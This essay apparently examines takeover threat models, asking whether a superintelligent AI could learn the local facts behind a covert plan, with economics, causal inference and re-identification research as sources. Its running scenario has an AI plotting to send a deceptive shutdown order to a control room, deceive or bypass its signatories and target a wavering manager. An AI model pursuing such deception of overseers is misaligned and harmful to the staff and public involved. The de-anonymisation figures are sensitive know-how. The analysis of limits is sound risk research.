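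TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a comparison that spread widely after Astra's launch, between Astra's score of 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from OpenAI's own, which has better memory, so the gap partly reflects the memory rather than the newer model. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness with the setting at its maximum.

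The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%, but the choice is less clear when comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In the Provider Adapter harness, with reasoning at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, but says that by this measure it no longer does. Astra cost much more than the human testers, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

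### Better methods or more practice?

One interpretation is that current AI systems need so much data because of today's methods. Children show that 100 million words can be enough for a learner with the right starting point. Ordinary changes to training have already cut data needs fivefold in one setting, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3's common harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year. In March, the benchmark results supported the claim that machines couldn't learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people, but that claim was wrong by September.

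Few-shot skill, meaning skill after only a few examples, may instead depend on a vast amount of earlier practice with similar things, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues. The paper observes that reasoning models do well in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and where a computer can check their answers during training, such as programming. It concludes that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

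They also suspect that models did well on earlier versions of their benchmark because they had practised on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. While Google's Gemini 3 was working on one of the older puzzles, its reasoning used the benchmark's standard colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model's training data included such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to its success.

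ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, which makes the same shortcut harder, though perhaps not impossible. Outsiders don't know what games Astra practised on, so they can't tell from its scores whether it learns better or was better prepared.

The contrast with people is also too sharp, because people's ability to learn quickly depends on earlier experience too, some of it acquired by the species through evolution rather than by the individual. Chess masters, for example, can reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, but they lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The two readings are compatible, and TabPFN fits both. Its speed on a new table depends entirely on the 130 million earlier ones, but a better method made those tables useful, and a computer could generate them without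 anyone collecting more data.

If the first reading is right, a superintelligence might need only a few weeks of a control room's logs to learn routines that would take a new employee a year. If the second is right, its speed would depend on how closely the control room resembled places it had already encountered. It might do very well in a ministry that works by email and badly in one where officials settle important matters in person, and it could be confident in both.

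A superintelligence could try to fill such gaps by inventing millions of ministries and practising on each, as Hollmann and colleagues did with tables. If real offices resembled the invented ones, this would prepare it for many kinds of office, including some that no person has seen, and it would need fewer observations to work out which kind it was dealing with. But the practice could teach it at most how often colleagues warn each other in car parks, not whether one of them had warned the night manager.

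Players of ARC-AGI-3 can get all the local evidence they need by playing. The games are deterministic, and a player who does badly on a level can restart it. ARC Prize cautions that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. An AI with only one attempt at its plan also could not start again after a mistake.

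## Which local facts leave no lasting trace?

The car-park conversation is missing from the archive because nobody wrote it down. Other facts about the same control room may be missing for other reasons. One operator can tell from a transformer's hum that something is wrong, but cannot say what he is listening for. A camera filmed last month's quarrel between two shift leaders, but the system has since recorded over the footage. The list of who holds which keys was accurate two years ago. The night manager has never received an order like the one the AI plans to send, so she has not decided what she would do.

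The AI's chances of filling these gaps vary. Two people remember the conversation, so somebody could ask them. A system that recorded the transformer along with the operator's reactions might learn his skill. The quarrel may survive in a complaint to the personnel office. The AI can estimate how likely the list of keys is to still be correct. But the manager's decision isn't there to be found, so the AI can at most learn what sort of decisions she tends to make.

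### Hayek on knowledge and calculation

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that no single mind ever has all the information needed to plan an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. Hayek was replying to economists such as Oskar Lange, who had argued in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. He thought they had misunderstood the problem. If a planner already knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic".

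Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might well collect. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change quickly, and statistics hide them by adding together things that differ in location or quality. A monthly figure for spare cargo space may be accurate without showing which ship has room tonight.

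*AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay that defends Hayek, says Lange later suggested that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than half a second. He may have been right, but a fast computer only helps with the logic. Even a superintelligence that did the logic far better than any planning board would still have to learn about tonight's ship from someone or something that had the information.

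Part of Hayek's argument is out of date. He claimed in 1945 that knowledge like the shipper's cannot, by its nature, enter into statistics, but the obstacle was the technology of the time. Printed tables could not capture such knowledge, whereas a modern booking system can list every ship and its free space, minute by minute.

Hayek thought that prices let people act on local facts without collecting them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The price leaves out most of the local detail, so an AI that saw only the price would know that tin had become scarcer but not why.

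Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, and said it would be absurd to hold a contest if everyone knew the winner in advance. He added that much of what people contribute to a market is an ability to notice opportunities, which they could not fully describe to a government agency. He thought economic theory could predict the general pattern that competition produces, but not particular events.

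*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) separates two claims in Hayek's case for free markets, that competition uses dispersed knowledge and that it creates new knowledge. Only the second is about facts that nobody could have collected. A race usually reveals which runner was already faster, and a coach with good training records might have guessed the winner. But if people acquire a taste for the food at a street's first restaurant, nobody could have recorded that taste before the restaurant opened, because it didn't exist yet.

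### Can AI collect local knowledge?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case. AI can digitise old paper records, learn skills by watching skilled people, and find patterns that no person could list. A head office could then obtain knowledge that once stayed with the person on the spot, and process much more of it.

They set this out in a model with a head office and two local managers. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value a manager could produce without the head office. Central ownership is certain to create more value than local ownership if

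λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if managers could produce a fifth of the value alone, the model favours central ownership when coordination raises the value by more than 60%. But this result assumes that local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, the same model favours local ownership, as Hayek did. The model doesn't establish whether AI can extract the knowledge, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have to support that claim with examples.

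Their examples come mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 it had a system that generated orders for each store from that store's sales. Store managers' knowledge of what customers wanted became much less valuable.

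These firms, however, installed equipment that recorded the conditions in every store every day, rather than deducing them from sparse data. An AI with access to such a system would know a great deal about biscuit sales, but no comparable system records what happens in the control room's car park. The examples show that local knowledge can be recorded when someone has a reason to pay for it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces and voices, handling rare situations with little data, and judging unusual preferences, but they expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. They also note that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions to local information matter most. An attempted takeover would presumably be such a period.

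Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also holds a lot of unwritten knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, so AI might help a local restaurant owner do without the franchise. He also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and planned economies. He mostly disagrees about who would gain power, and he doesn't deny that AI could make unwritten knowledge easier to transfer.

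The Cosmos Institute does deny it, at least for the kind of knowledge that matters most in a market. Its main example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences them as one impression and could not list them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge like this, which people have but cannot fully put into words.

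A machine may be able to learn a skill that people can't describe. Driving was one of Polanyi's examples, and the essay acknowledges that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving is mostly perception and movement, whereas the bank manager interprets what people mean. This difference is real, but the essay gives little evidence that it is a permanent barrier. Its better argument is that the data may be incomplete, because somebody decides what to record. A file with the transcript of the meeting and the accounts may omit the handshake and the pauses, although video would preserve them.

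The essay also discusses Sony's Walkman. Consumer surveys in 1979 suggested that nobody wanted a portable tape player that couldn't record, but Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway, and it succeeded. The essay concludes that no amount of survey data would have produced the Walkman, because the product itself helped create the demand. But the essay also says that Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. A superintelligence could have noticed the same hints and might reasonably have given the Walkman a good chance, although neither it nor Morita could have looked up whether the Walkman would sell.

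Tacit knowledge can also disappear before any machine learns it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies how young workers acquire practical skills that are hard to write down, and warns that automating their first jobs may interrupt this learning. If the control room stops training juniors, the last person who can interpret the transformer's hum may retire without teaching anyone else how.

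### Reading the past from its traces

The philosopher Carol Cleland provides some of the best support for the idea that lost facts can be recovered. Her paper *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002) defends geology, palaeontology and similar fields against the complaint that they can't test their claims by experiment. She says researchers in these fields compare rival explanations and search for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly shows which of them is best.

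Cleland thinks this works because causes and effects are spread unevenly in time. A past event usually leaves many scattered traces, and a few of them are enough to infer it. The asteroid that helped to kill off the dinosaurs left a crater, a worldwide layer rich in the metal iridium, and distinctively damaged grains of quartz. A geologist could infer the impact without finding all of these. In a short statement on the science-education site SERC (2012), Cleland adds that a decisive trace probably exists in such cases but may be hard to recognise. A superintelligence should be much better than people at recognising one.

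The philosopher Derek Turner argued in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that an event can leave many traces but still not enough evidence for scientists to choose between two accounts of it. Some processes destroy evidence: rock melts, bodies rot, and the sound of a conversation turns into a tiny amount of heat. If the destroyed traces were the only ones that distinguished the two accounts, the question can never be settled.

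It is risky to say which local facts have left no lasting trace. Turner once predicted that scientists would probably never learn the colours of dinosaurs, but by 2010 researchers had worked out some of them from microscopic structures in fossil feathers. A medieval scribe scraped a copy of Archimedes' works off its parchment to make a prayer book, and modern scientists have read much of the text with special lighting and X-rays. An AI could make more discoveries of this kind, so people's failure to find a trace is weak evidence that none exists.

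The asteroid impact is an unusually favourable case, though, because it released an enormous amount of energy and altered rocks all over the planet. The car-park conversation disturbed the nearby air for a few minutes. Phone records might show that the two colleagues met, but their words could survive only in their memories and in whatever they did afterwards.

### How fast information decays

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, work out how much we can learn about the past from the present. They begin with the idea, made famous by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, of an intellect that could calculate the past and the future because it knows the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it. They point out that deterministic laws are not enough to calculate the past, because each present state must also have only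 one possible past. If a marble can roll to the bottom of a bowl from any side and come to rest there, its final position does not show where it started.

Many processes also involve chance. Suppose a control room either requires a second signature on shutdown orders or doesn't, and each year there is a 5% chance that it switches to the other rule. Assume that both rules are equally common. The correlation between the rule now and the rule in the past is the chance that they match minus the chance that they differ. After one year that is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and each further year multiplies it by 0.9 again. After t years, the correlation is

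(1 − 2 × 0.05)^t = 0.9^t.

| Age of the record | Correlation | Chance that the rule is the same now | Information about the present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.90 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 5 years | 0.59 | 80% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 years | 0.35 | 67% | 0.09 bits |
| 20 years | 0.12 | 56% | 0.01 bits |

After ten years, the record is still right two times in three, but it has lost over 90% of its information. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, the table also shows how much someone who knows the present rule can infer about the old one. An AI with a ten-year-old archive can calculate that it should have 67% confidence in the record instead of trusting it completely, but it can't restore that confidence to 95% by calculation.

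Sober and Steel cite a general theorem behind this example. It applies to any system that can get from each of its states to every other, whose chances of change stay constant, and whose future depends on its past only through its present state. A technical condition also rules out fixed cycles. In such systems, the information that the present holds about the past shrinks towards zero exponentially fast.

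Information can last much longer when a system reaches a state it cannot leave. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size in which, at each step, one random individual reproduces and another dies. Without mutation, one of two traits eventually takes over permanently, and each trait's chance of doing so equals its original share of the population. The whole population is therefore twenty times as likely to have a trait now if everybody originally had it as if only 5% did, however long ago the process began. An irreversible local decision may likewise leave evidence for as long as its effects remain.

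How informative a feature is also depends on why it exists. Sober and Steel use Darwin's example of whales and fish. Both have fins, but fins help any animal swim, so they are weak evidence that the two are related. Similarities that serve no function are better evidence. Likewise, a backup generator reveals little about a control room's history if every control room needs one, but an odd spelling mistake in the control room's instructions might reveal which other office its staff copied them from.

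Copies can offset the decay. Suppose eleven control rooms adopted the same signature rule from one ministry circular ten years ago, and each has since changed independently at 5% a year. Any one of them is 67% likely to have the original rule today, but the majority of the eleven has an 89% chance of matching it. With a hundred or so control rooms, the majority would almost certainly match. Sober and Steel similarly argue that an ancient evolutionary ancestor with many living descendants can be easier to reconstruct than a recent one with few. Copies help an AI infer widespread practices and well-known events, but they help very little with a private remark that nobody repeated.

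### Chaos

An AI might know the present very well and still be unable to predict the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. It puts the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better, though newer systems have extended that limit somewhat.

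More precise measurement extends forecasts only slightly in such a system. If errors double every day, the AI needs initial measurements about a thousand times more precise to forecast ten days further ahead, since 2^10 is 1,024, and about a million times more precise to forecast twenty days further. Quantum physics also limits how precise a measurement can be, so some predictions are impossible for any intelligence.

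Statistics may remain predictable even when particular events aren't, as with climate and weather. But Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that this is unsettled. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how often that changes what a person decides, and people do many things, such as turning up for a shift, very reliably.

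Chaos and missing records need different remedies. If the AI doesn't know what the colleague said in the car park, one truthful answer from him would tell it. But to predict the weather a month ahead, it would need to know about tiny differences in the air all over the planet.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that an intelligent agent does not have to predict everything. People who can't forecast the weather build roofs, and a superintelligence could likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. It could also steer a chaotic system with small pushes, but others in the discussion pointed out that this requires the agent to keep observing and correcting the system. An AI that has only one attempt and little contact with the people its plan depends on would therefore do better to plan around unpredictable events than to rely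 on steering.

### Hints of unrecorded facts

An unrecorded fact may still affect things that people did record. The ministry probably has the colleague's reprimand on file. Phone data might put him and the night manager in the car park together for twelve minutes, and her emails the next day might be unusually cautious. A superintelligence could connect these hints even if no human investigator would think to look for them.

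Suppose that 2% of managers in her position have recently heard such a warning. Suppose also that each of the three hints is three times as probable if she heard one as if she didn't, and that the hints are otherwise independent. The odds that she heard a warning are then

(2 / 98) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0.55,

which is a probability of about 36%. The AI has made an impressive inference from three scraps of evidence, and the conversation still probably didn't happen. With two more hints of the same quality, the probability would be 83%.

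The result depends heavily on the three hints being independent. If the manager and her colleague are old friends who always chat in the car park, and she writes cautiously whenever he is in trouble, then the three hints are largely one hint, which raises the probability from 2% to only 6%. An AI that treated them as independent would estimate a probability six times too high.

Even an uncertain inference can be useful to a planner. Suppose 20% of all managers would refuse the order, but 90% of those who had heard a warning would. If there is a 36% chance that a particular manager heard one, her probability of refusing rises to about 44%, assuming the hints affect her decision in no other way. The AI still couldn't be sure what she would do, but it would have a good reason to approach somebody else.

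These hints are probably weakest where people have tried not to leave any. The colleague may have chosen the car park to avoid putting his warning in an email. If this is common, an AI that uses emails to estimate how often officials warn each other will underestimate it, and reading more emails won't correct the error.

Hints are also less useful for predicting a decision that nobody has made yet. The AI can learn from the manager's past that she is cautious, and perhaps that she has been worried lately. But if her choice depends on whether a colleague happens to walk in while she is reading the order, the AI can only estimate the odds from the previous day's records.

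## When do different local situations produce the same records?

Complete and accurate records can still fit more than one local situation. Suppose every switching order in a control room's archive carries two signatures, as the rules require. The second officer may read each order before he signs it, or he may sign a stack of blank forms every Monday so that nobody has to wake him at night. The forms would look the same in both cases. The difference matters to an AI that plans to send a strange order, because it would have to deceive two people in the first case and only one in the second.

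### Identifiability

Bayes' rule has a convenient version for comparing two possibilities:

P(checks | forms) / P(pre-signs | forms) = [P(checks) / P(pre-signs)] × [P(forms | checks) / P(forms | pre-signs)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. If both habits make these forms equally probable, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Any reasoner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of checking will have the same odds after reading the archive, whether it holds ten forms or ten million. A superintelligence might start with better odds because it knows more about how offices work, but the forms can't improve them.

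A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the idea, in 1949. Koopmans imagined a researcher with unlimited observations of a certain type, and asked what that researcher still wouldn't know. Only a different kind of data or an extra assumption could supply the missing knowledge.

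The likelihoods have to be exactly equal, however, and believers in the strong claim can reply that small differences add up. If each of 1,000 independent records is 1% more probable in one situation than in the other, together they multiply the odds by 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. A person might see no difference, while a superintelligence with accurate likelihoods could be nearly certain. Perhaps the officer's signatures are slightly more uniform when he writes fifty in a row, in which case scans of the forms might show which situation occurred. To answer this, sceptics need cases where different situations produce identical records, and elections provide some that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

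### Who voted?

A district is 40% group A and 60% group B, and half of its adults voted. If a and b are the turnout rates of the two groups, then

0.4a + 0.6b = 0.5.

Group A's turnout could be anything from 0 to 100%. Group B's would be 83% if nobody in group A voted, 17% if everybody in group A did, and somewhere in between otherwise. Every pair of rates that satisfies the equation produces the same total, so the total is no evidence for one such pair over another.

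The range depends heavily on overall turnout. If it was 90%, only 10% of the district's adults stayed at home. Even if all of them belonged to group A, 75% of that group would still have voted, so its turnout must be between 75% and 100%. By the same reasoning, group B's must be between 83% and 100%.

Researchers call this problem ecological inference, because the data describe environments, such as districts, instead of individuals. The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published the method of bounds in 1953. Cho and Manski (2008) reproduce their example of women employed in Chicago in 1940 in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*. Of these 409,853 women, 27,601 were not white, and 33,674 worked in domestic service. There were too few non-white women to fill all the domestic jobs, so at least 6,073 white women must have held them. The share of white women in domestic service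 was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, while the share of non-white women could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Cho and Manski point out that data on more precincts don't remove the ambiguity, because each precinct adds one equation and two unknowns. But breaking a total into parts can narrow the range. For example, the district with 50% turnout might consist of two precincts with 100 adults each. One has 70 members of group A and 30 voters, and the other has 10 members of group A and 70 voters. At most 30 + 10 = 40 of the 80 people in group A can have voted, so the group's turnout was no more than 50%. Group B's was between 50% and 83%. The AI can therefore infer that group B's turnout was at least as high as group A's, which it could not infer from the district total.

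A superintelligence would have to make an assumption to get a single answer. The statistician Leo Goodman considered the assumption that each group behaves the same way everywhere. The two precincts then give two equations in the same two unknowns, and the solution is 10% turnout for group A and 77% for group B. Goodman showed how strong an assumption this calculation requires and warned against relying on it in general.

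*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the 1968 US presidential vote for George Wallace, a segregationist, against the Black share of each county's population. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents. Someone who applied Goodman's assumption would conclude that Black voters supported Wallace more than white voters did. But in a survey at the time, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Wallace did better in those counties because white voters there supported him more strongly.

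### King's model

The political scientist Gary King, in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), tried to infer more from such data by combining the method of bounds with Goodman's approach. In each precinct, the totals restrict the two groups' rates to a line of possible pairs, like the one in the equation above. King's model also assumes that the pairs from all the precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. It uses all the precincts together to estimate the centre of this distribution, then estimates where each precinct probably lies on its own line. The estimates always fall within the bounds. King presented the method as reliable and reported more than 16,000 comparisons between its estimates and known answers.

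In 1998, David Freedman and colleagues tested King's model on several datasets that included the true individual answers. According to the summary in *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015), the model gave essentially the same estimates as Goodman's regression, and both were far from the truth. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King welcomed the critique but disputed parts of it.

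The difficulty is partly one of identifiability, because a precinct's own totals are equally compatible with every point on its line. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed distribution. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that local estimates are especially sensitive to the model's assumptions about how the two groups' rates vary together. When they tested old and new methods on election data with known answers, all the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted and to underestimate how many people split their votes between parties. These errors matter in practice because American lawyers regularly use such estimates in voting-rights cases.

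*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018), which King later co-wrote, narrows the range of possible answers without settling on a single number. It lets a group's behaviour vary from precinct to precinct, but only in a straight-line relationship with the group's share of the population. This assumption made the bounds about 45% narrower on average. The narrower bounds still contained the truth more than 97% of the time, whereas the original bounds always contain it if the totals are correct.

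### Strict managers and leaks

An AI usually needs to predict the effect of changing something, and records can be ambiguous about that effect even when they describe every individual correctly. Suppose the ministry's files cover so many offices that chance doesn't affect the percentages. Half the offices have strict managers and half have lenient ones. In a given year, 10% of the strict offices and 30% of the lenient ones leak a secret.

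Two explanations predict exactly the same files. In the first, strictness prevents leaks and the staff are much alike everywhere, so putting a strict manager into a lenient office lowers its risk of a leak from 30% to 10%. In the second, half the offices have careful staff, and strict managers prefer to work in those offices. The manager then makes no difference, and a careless office still has a 30% risk after a strict manager arrives. An AI that is keeping its plan secret and considers the two explanations equally likely can do no better than predict a 20% risk after the change, but the actual risk is 10% under the first explanation and 30% under the second.

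The error can even reverse the sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of a drug that lowers survival overall: 40% of patients would survive if no one took it, and 25% if everyone did. Yet in the records, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps them but kills the rest. The records make the drug look good because doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

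### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result about such cases, building on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three layers of questions. Questions about seeing concern which things tend to occur together, such as whether strict offices have fewer leaks. Questions about doing concern the effects of an action, such as replacing a manager. Questions about imagining concern what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether last year's leak would have occurred under a different manager.

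According to the causal hierarchy theorem, complete information about one layer almost never determines everything about the layers above it. The theorem covers systems without causal loops that have a finite number of observed variables, each with a finite number of possible values. "Almost never" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions when going from seeing to doing, since every such system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some action.

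More intelligence doesn't help with this. Bareinboim and colleagues note that no amount of computing time or data from a lower layer makes up for the missing information. But the theorem implies only that some causal questions will remain open, and it concerns data without causal assumptions. They caution that it is not "a general impossibility result for causal inferences", and much of their paper is about assumptions that make such inferences possible. For instance, if the AI knows which variables can affect which, it can often calculate the effect of an action from observations alone.

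A real ministry's files would also contain more than observations. They might include reports of past experiments, or a memo explaining that a strict manager took over an office because it leaked. If a model is trained on most of what people have written, its training data also includes a great deal about what causes what. The theorem would apply in full only to an AI that had nothing but tables of who managed which office and which offices leaked.

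Experiments don't settle everything either. In another of the paper's examples, half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. No trial that records only treatment and recovery can distinguish these cases, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. If the treatment does nothing, a patient who took it and died would have died anyway, but if it saves half and kills half, he would have lived without it.

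The same could be true of officials. Even if a polite reminder left the proportion who obey unchanged, it might still make some officials obedient and others suspicious. To use reminders safely on the night manager, an AI would need to know which kind of official she is. It might be able to tell if the two kinds differ in something the files record, such as age or length of service.

### What each assumption buys

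Manski's field is called partial identification. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), researchers in the field usually work out the range of values that the data alone allow, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the range.

In the manager example, the AI has to compare the leak rate if every office had a strict manager with the rate if every office had a lenient one. The records show each case for only half the offices, because no office had both kinds of manager in the same year. If every manager were strict, the half that already have strict managers would leak 10% of the time and the other half could leak anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the overall rate would be between 5% and 55%. If every manager were lenient, it would be between 15% and 65%, because the offices that already have lenient managers leak 30% of the time. Strictness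 might therefore lower the leak rate by as much as 60 percentage points or raise it by as much as 40.

| Assumption | Effect of strict managers on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| None | between 60 points lower and 40 points higher |
| Strictness never causes a leak | between 60 points lower and no change |
| Also, strict managers are not in the more leak-prone offices | between 20 points lower and no change |
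| The ministry assigned managers by lottery | exactly 20 points lower |

The range in the top row is half as wide as the range before anyone looked at the files, which ran from 100 points lower to 100 points higher. But it doesn't establish whether strictness helps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds are often uninteresting in practice for this reason, though they become powerful when combined with other assumptions. The range in the third row is much more useful, and its two ends correspond to the two explanations we started with.

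But each extra assumption could be false. Very strict managers sometimes provoke leaks, and a ministry might send its strictest managers to its leakiest offices. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. He criticises researchers for assuming whatever it takes to get a single number. An AI could make the same mistake, and readers couldn't tell from its precise forecast how much it relied on such assumptions.

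Some assumptions are weak enough to be fairly safe. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) narrows the range given by the method of bounds by assuming only the direction of certain relationships, not their size. A superintelligence might be much better than people at judging which such assumptions hold in a particular ministry. Even when the records are ambiguous, it could use what it knows about other ministries to rule out part of the range.

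The AI also doesn't need to decide which explanation is true before it acts. Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret, which picks the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. For example, the AI might accept the table's third row and consider putting a strict manager into a lenient office. If making the change would harm its plan as much as 5 extra points of leak risk, the shortfall from a useless change is 5 points. Leaving the lenient manager in place could miss a 20-point reduction in risk, which is a shortfall of 15 after subtracting the 5 points of harm avoided. The rule therefore favours the change. But it only limits how much the AI can lose by choosing wrongly. If the AI has one attempt and the plan fails unless the office keeps the secret, a risk of up to 30% remains.

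### Combining different records

A second kind of record can sometimes settle a question that many records of the first kind can't. On their own, the signed forms don't show whether the second officer reads the orders, and neither does the building's door-pass log, which records only when people come and go. But if forms written at three in the morning carry his signature, and the log shows that he was never in the building at night, he probably signed them in advance.

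The AI could also learn more about the effect of strict managers by checking how much their offices leaked before they arrived. If those offices already leaked less under lenient managers, careful staff are the more likely explanation. The best evidence would be records from a year when the ministry assigned managers by lottery, because the AI could then estimate the average effect without running an experiment. A superintelligence would be good at finding such records. People keep many kinds of records for many purposes, so ambiguity in any single archive is weak evidence that the whole collection is ambiguous.

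Combining records often requires an assumption too. In Manski's example, a researcher uses separate data from three clinicians to estimate how likely patients are to survive a treatment. The data alone put the survival rate between 40% and 70% for the first clinician's patients, between 20% and 60% for the second's, and between 50% and 100% for the third's. If the researcher assumes that the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The second and third ranges are enough to give this result, so the first clinician's data add nothing to it, even though their range is the narrowest.

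If the groups differ, the combined range may be wrong for all of them. Survival rates of 65%, 30% and 80% would fit the three clinicians' data perfectly, but all three are outside the combined range of 50% to 60%. An AI that pools records from a thousand control rooms takes the same risk whenever it assumes the night manager's control room works like the others.

### The general thesis

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more rival accounts equally well. Some have argued that scientific theories are always in this position. On a view associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, nobody tests a theory by itself, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions. When a prediction fails, a scientist can keep the theory and change one of those assumptions, as astronomers did when they blamed Mercury's odd orbit on an undiscovered planet.

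People still disagree about whether this is a serious problem for science. Manski cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who dismissed it as a "philosopher's problem", and a recent encyclopedia entry that calls the question unresolved. Many scientists would choose the simplest theory that fits. Manski knows of no good reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he doubts even more that choosing them leads to good decisions. The success of short laws in physics is a better argument for simplicity than he allows. But simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations for the leaks, because they are about equally simple.

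The argument about local conditions doesn't depend on the general thesis. Someone could believe that evidence eventually settles every question in physics, including the rival explanations of a falling apple, and still accept that we can't tell from a turnout of 50% how many people in group A voted. The local claim is only that two particular situations would produce the same records of a certain kind. This makes it much easier to prove than the general thesis. It is also much easier to overcome, because the AI needs only one more record that would differ between the two situations to tell them apart.

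## How do current systems identify people and places from a few clues?

Researchers also put names to anonymous data by combining records, and a few clues can narrow the search greatly. Picking one person out of 330 million, roughly the population of the United States, takes about 28 bits of information. Someone's sex supplies one bit. A date of birth supplies about 15, because a year has 365 days and people's ages range over most of a century. A five-digit postcode would supply another 15 if the country's 30,000 or so postcodes had equal populations, but they don't, so it supplies somewhat less. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total for the three facts at 29.7 bits, slightly more than enough, though the sum assumes that the facts are independent.

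Even when clues carry enough bits on average to identify everybody, some people will share the same combination by chance. Suppose a postcode has 25,000 residents. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and 78 possible ages give about 57,000 combinations, or more than two for each resident. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability that nobody else has a particular resident's combination is (1 − 1/57,000)^24,999, or about 64%.

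Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The share fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the ZIP code estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

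Someone who is unique in a dataset remains anonymous until their details can be matched to a list of names. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a voter list, which shows each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and can therefore link a named person to a medical record with the same three facts. Sweeney later tested this on volunteers who had published their DNA. About 579 of them had given all three facts, and her team named 241, or 42%, according to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. Many of the other 338 were probably also unique, but the team did not find them in the public records it searched.

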